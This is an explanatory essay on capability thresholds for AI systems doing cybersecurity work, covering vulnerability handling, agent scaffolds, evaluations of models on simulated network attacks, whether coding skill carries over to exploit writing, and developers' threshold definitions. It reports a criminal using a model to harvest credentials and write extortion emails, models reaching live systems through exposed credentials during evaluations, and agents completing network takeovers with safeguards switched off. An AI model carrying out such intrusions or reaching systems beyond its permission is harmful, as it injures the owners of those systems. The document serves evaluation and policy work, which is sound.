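# Capability thresholds for AI systems that do cybersecurity work

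## What cybersecurity work involves and how AI agents take part in it

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping computers, networks and the data on them under their owners' control. Much of this work involves attacking those systems, because owners want to find weaknesses before an intruder does. AI models now do part of this work for both defenders and criminals, and the companies that build the models have to decide how good at hacking a model may become before it needs extra precautions. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. Developers began writing thresholds in 2023, when governments at the Bletchley Park summit named cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. They did so because evidence about risks emerges more slowly than abilities grow, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI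 Safety Report 2026*, and a threshold lets a company decide in advance how to respond.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Following a single flaw introduces most of the vocabulary and jobs in cybersecurity. Suppose a small retailer runs its shop on a web server, the program that answers requests from customers' browsers. Volunteers maintain this program and publish its source code. The code contains a mistake that makes the server return a private file when it receives a certain oddly formed request. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit.

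Vulnerabilities can exist outside code. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weak procedures and weak physical controls, so an unlocked server room would count, as would a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who asks. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, notes that flaws can enter as early as a system's design and as late as its deployment, so a well-written program can still be open to attack if it is set up badly.

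A researcher is the first to find the retailer's flaw. She may have read the source code, or sent the program thousands of malformed inputs and watched for odd behaviour. If the volunteers had kept their code private, she would have needed reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from the compiled version that machines run. For now the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. To show that it matters, she writes an exploit, a program or input that makes use of a vulnerability. Hers is only a few lines long, but exploits for a modern browser or operating system can take an expert weeks because the makers have added protections meant to stop attackers from using flaws to break in. Many real flaws never lead to a working exploit.

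She reports the flaw privately, and the volunteers start with triage: they reproduce it, judge how bad it is and decide what to put it ahead of in the queue. These queues have grown. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). He credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

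The volunteers then patch the flaw by changing the code, checking that the change breaks nothing else and releasing a new version. They also publish the flaw as a CVE entry, which NIST's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* defines as containing an identification number, a description and at least one public reference. From then on the flaw is an N-day, meaning a vulnerability that has been disclosed and usually has a fix available.

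The retailer is no safer until its administrator notices the announcement, tests the new version with the shop's own software and installs it, perhaps at night when few customers are buying. In the meantime, every attacker who reads the entry knows that unpatched servers have a hole. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch once a vulnerability is public. They pointed to a research team that had quickly reproduced hundreds of known vulnerabilities from public information alone.

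While the old version is still running, somebody watches the logs. This monitoring produces a stream of alerts, most of them harmless, which analysts also triage. If an alert turns out to be a stranger fetching the private file, staff begin incident response. They work out what the intruder reached, shut the intruder out, restore what was damaged and tell the customers. Afterwards the retailer might pay for a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report how far they got. They would try weak passwords and forgotten accounts as well as the web server. Governance, which is a larger share of the field than outsiders tend to expect, means deciding before any of this how quickly updates must be installed, who may take the shop offline and which risks the business will accept.

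### How much of the work is programming

Little of what happened to the retailer was ordinary programming. The researcher read code and wrote a little, the volunteers wrote a fix, and everyone else read alerts, ran installers, made phone calls or set rules.

The US government's NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity divides the field into work roles. According to NIST's *Getting Started with the NICE Framework*, a work role is a grouping of work for which a person or team is responsible, and it need not match anyone's job. The administrator of a small firm, for example, may fill several roles. The framework lists the tasks in each role and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. In April 2026, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* added a role for supply-chain risk, bringing the total to 42.

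CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publishes an index of the roles that need each skill. It lists seven roles under *Skill in writing code in a currently supported programming language* and seven under *Knowledge of programming language structures and logic*. Only four roles are on both lists (secure software development, systems testing, data analysis and vulnerability analysis), so ten roles need at least one of the two.

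| Category of work | Roles | Roles that call for writing code or knowing programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and governance | 17 | 1 |
| Design and development | 9 | 5 |
| Implementation and operation | 7 | 2 |
| Protection and defence | 7 | 2 |
| Investigation | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 10 |

Ten is a generous count of programming roles, since it includes one governance role, cybersecurity instruction, whose description covers only training and awareness. The governance category also includes legal advice, privacy compliance and executive leadership. Judging by the descriptions, perhaps two of the 42 roles, secure software development and secure systems development, consist mainly of building software. Incident response and digital forensics are technical, but they are on neither of CISA's lists. SFIA's *USA National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE)*, part of an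 international skills catalogue, matches the defensive cybersecurity role with jobs such as security operations centre analyst. That role falls in between, because CISA's index lists it under knowledge of programming languages but not under skill in writing code.

These figures are rough. CISA's knowledge list follows the 2024 version of the framework, and both lists predate the newest role. The framework counts roles rather than people, so a role that employs a few lawyers counts as much as one that employs many analysts. Many incident responders also write short scripts, whether or not a catalogue lists the skill.

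The framework also leans towards defence. NIST's *Change Logs* record that in March 2025 it lost two categories, Cyberspace Effects and Cyberspace Intelligence, whose roles are now in the Defense Department's own framework. None of the remaining titles mentions exploit writing or penetration testing. So "two in 42" is a fair description of the work of protecting an organisation, but probably a poor description of attack work, where people spend more of the day reading and writing code.

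### How an agent works on a security task

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results, until a task ends. Testers often give an agent a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle solved by retrieving a hidden string. The model receives a written instruction and a description of its tools, typically a command line on a machine that can reach the target. It writes a command, and the software around it runs the command and returns any output, such as a list of files or an error message. The model then writes some reasoning about what the result might mean and issues another command. It may write a small program and correct it when it fails, or drop one idea and go back to an earlier one. The loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the agent submits the string, gives up or reaches a set limit.

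The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model tools and memory, and sometimes lets it delegate to copies of itself. A long attack generates more text than the model can read at once, so the agent needs stored notes on which machines it has visited and which passwords it has found. Scaffolds range from simple to elaborate, and the same model may do noticeably better in one than in another.

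A model's token budget is the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens for short tasks and up to 100 million for attacks on simulated networks. The institute keeps the first limit low so that it can compare models from different years, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A claim that a model can or cannot break into something is therefore incomplete without the token budget and scaffold, because the same model may succeed with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

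### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the agents of 2026

Automated systems were hacking without human help before language models could hack at all. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven competing systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. The systems relied on automated program analysis and worked in an environment built for the contest, which was much simpler than an ordinary company network.

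The AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier language models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its first cyber tests were little more than probing questions in a chat. In the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025.

Within a few months, agents were then being used outside the laboratory. Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe that summer's events in Schneier on Security. In June an agent company, XBOW, took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which firms reward outsiders for reporting flaws, after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities. In August the seven teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. The same month Anthropic reported that it had disrupted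 a criminal who used its model Claude to explore networks, harvest credentials and write extortion emails. Schneier and his co-authors concluded that AI agents already rivalled elite human hackers and sometimes surpassed them. That was probably premature as a claim about sophistication. A thousand submissions are better evidence of speed and scale than of skill, and at the time no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

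In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated network where an agent can attempt a whole multi-step attack. The range has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

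The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had solved a much harder cyber range in every completed run. Their cyber safeguards were switched off, and no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

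Attacks on real networks look more ordinary. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached live systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new weaknesses. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers had adopted agent frameworks designed for authorised testing.

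Defenders can use the same models, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. On the retailer's web server, for example, an attacking agent that guesses wrong can usually try again, but a defending agent with permission to change the server could take the shop offline with one wrong guess.

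## Is cybersecurity programming at a higher level of abstraction?

Perhaps two of the 42 roles in the NICE framework consist mainly of building software. Yet the models that took over simulated networks in 2026 were general-purpose models that also write code very well. One way to reconcile these facts is to describe cybersecurity as programming at a higher level of abstraction, because a security specialist works on a whole system of programs rather than the single program an ordinary programmer works on.

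The idea that cybersecurity is programming at a higher level of abstraction contains two claims. The first is that every security task comes down to reading, writing and running programs. The second is a prediction that an AI model that gets better at coding will get better at security without special training. Either could be true without the other. A coding model might improve at security tasks that have nothing to do with programs because it reasons better. And exploit writing might be a kind of programming so unusual that practice on ordinary code helps little.

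If AI systems get better at hacking as they get better at programming, a company that sets out to build a better coding assistant may cross a hacking threshold without meaning to. Rising coding scores would then be an early warning.

### Exploits as programs

The case for the first claim has four steps:

1. What a computer does next depends on its code, the contents of its memory and the input it receives.
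2. Anyone who chooses the input therefore has some control over what the computer does, which makes sending input a form of programming.
3. An attack is a choice of inputs that makes a system do something its owner did not permit.
4. So an attack is a program, and defence consists of limiting which programs outsiders can run.

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers gradually stopped bringing their own code to a target. They found that they could arrange data so that the target ran pieces of its own existing code for them, and then that they could string many such pieces together. The pieces became something like a set of instructions, which attackers used to write programs. Bratus and colleagues call the result a weird machine, meaning a computer that exists inside the target by accident and that an attacker programs by sending carefully made input.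 They compare an exploit to a mathematical proof, because a working exploit demonstrates that the target can perform a computation its designers thought impossible.

Six years later, Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gave the idea exact definitions. It starts with the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The real program is an attempt to imitate this intended machine on a general-purpose computer. The computer's state at any moment is everything in its memory plus its place in the program. Many of the computer's possible states correspond to states of the intended machine, and some are brief steps between them. The rest are weird states, which have no meaning in the design.

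A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program usually keeps running, but it applies its ordinary operations to memory contents they weren't designed to handle, so each new input can have an effect the programmer never planned. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a good starting point, entering a weird state from it, and then sending inputs that violate one of the system's security properties.

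Dullien's worked example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, so each has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The server is secure if an attacker who sends *n* messages obtains someone else's secret with probability at most *n*/2³², which is no better than guessing. Dullien then supposes, unrealistically, that the attacker can flip any single bit of the server's main memory at any moment.

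He wrote the server in two ways. One version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record holds the location of the next, and an attacker can get the secret out by flipping a single bit. The other version keeps its records in a plain table and searches it from top to bottom. He proved that flipping a bit in this version gives an attacker almost no advantage. If the server was secure beforehand, an attacker who couldn't flip a bit could achieve the same results with at most 10,000 extra messages. The two servers give the same answers in normal use, so a programmer who tested only whether the software worked would have no reason to think one was less safe than the other.

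This strongly supports the first claim as it applies to exploits. It also shows why even good programmers find exploits hard to write. The designer of a normal programming language documents what each instruction does, but an attacker has to discover the weird machine's instructions by experiment. Those instructions are usually awkward to use, and nobody knows in advance how much they can accomplish. According to Dullien, experts have repeatedly declared flaws unexploitable and been wrong.

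### What the account leaves out

An abstraction lets a programmer use something without knowing how it works. Someone who writes a line of code to save a file does not think about the disk, and would finish very little if they had to. Writing an exploit does require knowing how the layers underneath work. Bratus and colleagues describe an exploit as a program for all the target's layers at once, from the algorithm through the operating system down to the hardware, including every bug in every layer. An attacker looks for places where a layer does not behave as the programmers who built on it assumed.

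Bratus and colleagues illustrate this with an old hoax. When email was plain text, a chain letter warned that reading a certain message would wreck the reader's computer. Experts laughed because text could not do that. Then Microsoft promoted email that could carry active content, and within a few years "do not open messages from strangers" was serious advice. The experts had been right about plain-text email but failed to notice when a different system replaced it. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) gives a harder case, the Spectre flaw of 2018, which let attackers read data they should not have seen. The leak came from correct software running on processors that work ahead by guessing what the software will do next, so no single line of code was at fault.

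"Higher level of abstraction" is a poor description of exploit work, which is often at a lower level than ordinary programming and spans more levels at once. Exploits can still be considered programs. In *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, Bratus and Shubina hold that exploit programming differs technically from normal programming in only three ways: the target's engineers did not anticipate the computation, its vendor does not want it, and making it reliable takes a deeper understanding of how the target is actually built, regardless of its documentation. They were arguing against laws to restrict exploits, which gave them a reason to make the difference look small. Even so, the third difference is large, because they consider working out how the exploit must fit into the rest of the system the most demanding part of the job.

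The second and stronger objection is about permission. In Dullien's account, security properties are part of the specification, so somebody has to state them. Nobody can tell from the password server's code who ought to see which secret. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the server works exactly as its programmer intended and never enters a weird state. By Dullien's definition this is not exploitation, although the owner has certainly suffered a breach. The AI models that reached live systems in the summer of 2026 mostly got in by such basic means.

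The claim that cybersecurity is programming can include manipulating people if they count as part of the machine, but it then no longer identifies which skills the work requires. Bratus and Shubina allow that part or all of an exploit may be a recipe for a person to follow. On that reading, phoning a help desk and talking an employee into resetting a password is programming, but so are sales and management. Being able to debug an operating system gives a person no particular advantage on such a call.

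Opponents are a further difficulty because they react to being investigated. An intruder who notices the security team may hide, hurry or destroy something, whereas a program stays the same when someone reads it. Dullien does include an opponent, but in a game with fixed rules, where the attacker chooses a range of strategies in advance and the defender stores a secret. On a company network, both sides change their plans as they go, and neither knows everything the other can do.

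The first claim is therefore true of exploits that push software into states its designers did not intend, but not of cybersecurity as a whole, unless "programming" means almost anything people do on purpose.

### Whether coding skill carries over

The prediction also assumes that finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing code, that training a model to code builds this knowledge, and that the model can then use it for security without much practice at security tasks.

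Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), argues that a model that can review code, find vulnerabilities and fix them also has the knowledge to attack, just as doctors can't learn to treat poisonings without also learning how to poison. Anthropic's release practice fits this view. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. The public form has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain cybersecurity tasks, so the company restricts the use of the skill without removing it from the model.

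*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its hacking abilities, which emerged from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It adds that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports gains across software engineering, reasoning, computer use and research assistance.

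This is good evidence from people who know how the company trained the model, but it doesn't fully support the prediction. The word "explicitly" still allows for a great deal of security material in the training data, which included public information from the internet. Coding is also only one of three causes that Carlini and colleagues name. To isolate its effect, researchers would need models that differ only in coding practice, but successive commercial models differ in many ways at once. Other developers describe the link more cautiously. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says only that strong coding models "may also be capable" of automating security tasks, and Meta tests for this separately.

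Growth rates are a second kind of evidence. The AI Security Institute measures the length of a cyber task by how long an expert would take to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using results from METR, a non-profit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period. At those rates, task length grows about sixfold in a year for cyber work and sevenfold for software.

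The difference between the two figures is too small to be meaningful, since leaving out any one model gives a cyber estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the agreement depends on when the estimate was made. In November 2025 the institute's estimate for cyber was 8 months, which would have looked clearly different. The test tasks also make a match more likely, because they are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, the part of security closest to programming. And two abilities can improve at the same rate because both depend on a third, such as the ability to work through a long problem without losing track.

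In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) relied on the link between coding and hacking to argue that the new cyber abilities should have surprised nobody. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He first cited a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. He also cited a series of zero-day discoveries: one flaw in the SQLite database in a 2024 DARPA contest, 15 by a Berkeley team in spring 2025 and about 20 by Google's Big Sleep agent that summer.

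The first exhibit shows that coding was on trend. It shows the same for hacking only if the two move together, which is the point in dispute. Mythos Preview's score of 93% is also further from the forecast than it looks, because the forecast implied that models would fail 13% of the tasks and Mythos Preview failed about half as many. The second exhibit is about finding flaws, but the sharpest change in 2026 was in exploiting them.

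Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's exploit development a step change over earlier models.

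The prediction is that hacking ability and general ability rise together, though not necessarily smoothly. A jump in hacking is therefore consistent with it if general ability jumped too. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that Mythos Preview made a similar jump on an index of general capability. If only the cyber index had jumped, special training would have been the natural explanation.

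### Skills that did not rise together

Averages like these can hide large differences between security skills. A month before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic described its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. When Anthropic had it try to turn the flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

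Opus 4.6 was already an excellent programmer, but its coding skill let it do only one half of an attacker's job and almost none of the other half, writing exploits. Predicting exploit writing from its coding scores would have been badly wrong in March and roughly right in April. This is a problem for anyone setting a threshold, because the coding scores gave an early warning that then seemed false for a while.

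Meanwhile, finding flaws, the skill that had come first, seemed to improve little. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at it than earlier models on a fixed budget. Companies recorded far more vulnerabilities after its release, but they were also spending far more to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

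Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), an older comparison, tested agents on exploiting and patching flaws in real systems. Coding tools did better at patching, the part that looks most like coding. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both products for programmers, patched 90% and 87.5% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5% and 57.5%. Agents with a scaffold made for the study had more even results, patching 45% to 60% and exploiting 40% to 67.5%. Part of the apparent gap between the two skills may therefore come from the software around the model.

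AI systems are less reliable at patching than those scores suggest. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Luo summarises a study by the password-manager company 1Password in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote security fixes. Only about a quarter of the fixes were acceptable. The others failed to fix the vulnerability properly or changed how the application worked, and about 5% of the fixes introduced a new vulnerability.

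Writing secure code seems to be the cybersecurity skill that tracks general coding ability least. In *HardSecBench* (2026), which covers code that describes computer hardware, models produced working designs far more often than secure ones, and their security scores correlated only weakly with their general coding ability. Allowing five attempts produced more working designs but hardly changed the security results, because models tended to repeat the same weaknesses. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Claude models lead one benchmark that tests whether code works, while the smaller Qwen model beats Claude Opus 4.5 on another that scores the security of generated code.

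These results are weaker evidence about ability than they appear. The hardware benchmark gave models only a description of what the design should do, so a model that knew the protections could fail by leaving them out. *TOSSS* (2026) tests whether models lack security knowledge or just don't apply it. It has models choose between secure and insecure versions of 1,000 functions, first with no hint and then with an instruction to pick the most secure one. Four of the 14 models scored above 0.85 with no hint, where guessing would give about 0.5, and scores generally rose with the instruction. The models had much of the security skill they seemed to lack, but had not used it. This matters less for attack, where the person giving the instructions asks for a break-in directly.

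Special training can still help. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models trained for security work. The training made them substantially better at it, while their scores for writing secure code stayed close to those of comparable general models. It is fair to say that the largest models learned to hack without special training, but a small model with security training may be better at security work than you would expect from its coding scores.

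### Four jobs

Exploit development is the strongest evidence for both claims. An exploit is a program for a machine that nobody designed, as Bratus and Dullien describe, and it either runs or fails. Models became good at writing exploits as they improved in general, though later and more suddenly than people would have expected from their coding scores. The work is still programming, although the protections in modern browsers and operating systems make it harder.

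Reverse engineering fits the first claim almost as well, although it works backwards from a finished program, usually without the names and comments that made the original code readable. Bratus and Shubina list it among the ways to learn how a target is actually built. The evidence for the prediction is weaker here. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source software, and the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks include reverse engineering, but the institute's trend combines it with other skills. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that real work often depends on combining specialised tools, such as reverse-engineering suites, with planning and memory, and that common tests do not cover all of this.

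Network intrusion is only partly programming. An intruder may write or adapt an exploit, but spends most of the time finding out which machines exist, trying passwords and deciding where to go next. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, shows how much deciding where to go next matters. When testers gave agents a whole domain that hosted nine puzzles, instead of one puzzle at a time, the agents did not solve all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between leads, whereas a human tester concentrated on the promising ones. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models also struggled in noisy, open-ended settings and needed people to set objectives and correct errors.

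The same weakness was still visible in the spring of 2026. According to Meserole, Mythos Preview completed every task in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. On CyScenarioBench, where an agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish, Epoch AI lists its score as 29.2% and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro as zero. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, a summary of the AI Security Institute's April tests, concluded that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. By December two OpenAI models were solving a harder range, though it had no one monitoring it, so the prediction has also held up for intrusion, with a delay. The earlier models mostly lacked the ability to keep a long plan in order, which is closer to Anthropic's "autonomy" than to its "code".

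The last job is to decide whether a hospital should take a system offline during an attack. Suppose analysts find signs of an intruder on the network that carries patient records. Disconnecting the records system may stop the intruder from encrypting or stealing the records, but nurses would lose access to medication charts and surgeons would lose access to scans. In a simple model, disconnecting is right when *p* × *D* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the chance the intruder will do serious damage if the system stays up, *D* is the harm disconnecting would prevent, and *C* is the harm it would cause.

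Technical skill helps in estimating *p*, because someone has to read the logs, identify the intruder's tools and judge how far the intruder can reach. Models are getting better at related questions. Aitel and Geer wrote in 2025 that people would have to decide which bugs mattered, because AI could not work out whether an attacker could reach a flaw in a given setting. A year later, human experts who checked 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But a rating describes a flaw in software, and *p* also depends on what the intruder wants and how they will react when the analysts start cutting off their access.

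*D* and *C* depend on facts that aren't in the code, such as how many patients are in surgery, whether the paper backups work and whether the nearest hospital can take ambulances. Meserole names healthcare among the sectors with many small, under-resourced operators, where there may be nobody on duty who knows both the network and the wards. The decision also needs someone who has the authority to make it and will be held responsible if a patient is harmed. The first claim fails here because reading code can't settle how much delay to surgery is acceptable. The prediction is untested. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks. A model may judge such cases well, but its coding scores would give the hospital little reason to expect that.

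## How thresholds for offensive capability are defined

Because a model's coding scores don't reliably indicate how well it can hack, developers define their thresholds by the attacks it could carry out or help with, and they test for those attacks directly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares four types of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold is a probability or amount of harm that a company will not accept. It is closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. An outcome threshold is a particular harmful event that a model might make possible. A capability threshold is a less direct measure of harm than a risk threshold but is easier to test. Most developers have chosen capability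 thresholds for cyber.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with a fair amount of protection against exploits) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (presumably flaws that an attacker could use in practice). OpenAI introduces both examples with the word "including", so a model that removed some other bottleneck would also be High.

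A model can also be Critical in either of two ways. It could find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every severity level and in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. Or it could devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack, given only a broad goal. OpenAI repeated this definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model.

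The two levels differ in how well protected the target is, how much a human contributes and whether the attack has to be new. A model could reach High by automating methods that criminals already use. Neither definition contains a number. OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many" or how often a model must succeed before it "can" do something, so a model that builds an exploit once in a hundred attempts might or might not qualify. Neither definition specifies an amount of harm, so OpenAI has to assume that a model with these abilities would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards.

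Google DeepMind's Cyber uplift level 1 covers a model that helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". It doesn't specify the target, the attacker or the skill. The Frontier Model Forum classifies it as a capability threshold, but in practice it is closer to a risk threshold, because applying it requires estimating how many more attacks would happen and how much harm they would do.

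### How other companies differ

Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. Cyber 1 is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them, so whether a model reaches it depends partly on how fast defenders are. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams. It is the clearest case of a cyber threshold that has little to do with programming, because a model could cause such damage without breaking into anything.

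Microsoft defines four capability levels, mainly by who benefits. At Medium, the model helps a low-skilled person with minor attacks such as phishing. At High, it gives a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. At Critical, it enables a low-skilled person to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets. Including experts is unusual, as the Frontier Model Forum observes that most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and give little coverage to skilled, well-funded groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm.

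Amazon describes the attacker it has in mind more exactly than anyone else, as a person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cybersecurity. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if this person could use it to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon also specifies publicly available research and tools as the baseline for comparison.

xAI, one of the twelve developers whose policies appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, took a different route. Its August 2025 framework set a limit on how the finished system behaves, requiring it to answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests it is supposed to refuse. That limit measures the safeguards. A model could become far better at hacking and still pass, as long as it kept refusing.

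The table compares the wording in force in January 2026. "Not stated" means the definition does not specify. The entry for Anthropic comes from a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

| Threshold | Who acts | Target | Human help | Novelty | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | The model | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Little, since the work is automated | Not required | Not stated |
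| OpenAI Critical | The model, with tools | Hardened, including critical systems | None, or only a broad goal | Zero-days or new strategies | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind Cyber uplift 1 | A person with the model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Severe |
| Meta Cyber 1 | The model | Company network that follows best practice | None implied | Not required | Compromise of the whole network |
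| Meta Cyber 2 | The model | Popular, well-secured software | None implied | Critical zero-days | Not stated |
| Meta Cyber 3 | Not stated | Individuals or companies | Not stated | Not required | Widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft High | A person of low to medium skill | May include critical infrastructure | The person directs the attack | New zero-days are one example | Highly disruptive or destructive |
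| Microsoft Critical | A low-skilled person or a well-resourced expert | Hardened, in the expert's case | The person directs the attack | New strategies, in the expert's case | Not stated |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Not stated | The model automates exploitation | New vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A person or the model | Not stated | Some or none | New zero-days are one example | Destructive |

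Most of these definitions cover models that let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a sign of serious danger. But companies write that help must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining these words, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. Two companies could therefore test the same model, get the same results and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed a threshold.

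### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains four thresholds, none of which is for hacking. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one is for automating research. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk report that the company published in August has no cyber chapter, rating or threshold either, although cyber incidents prompted many of its changes. Anthropic kept cyber separate in September, when its system card for Mythos 5.1 reported cyber results in a different chapter from the results that the policy requires.

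In an appendix to the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic explains in general terms how it chooses which risks to cover. It argues that studying a few risks closely produces better safeguards than spreading the same effort over many. It gives priority to risks that combine great damage with high likelihood, and in which AI plays a clear part. Kinds of attack that have been rare or mild in the past rank lower, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Risks that are hard to notice early and respond to rank higher, because prevention matters more for them.

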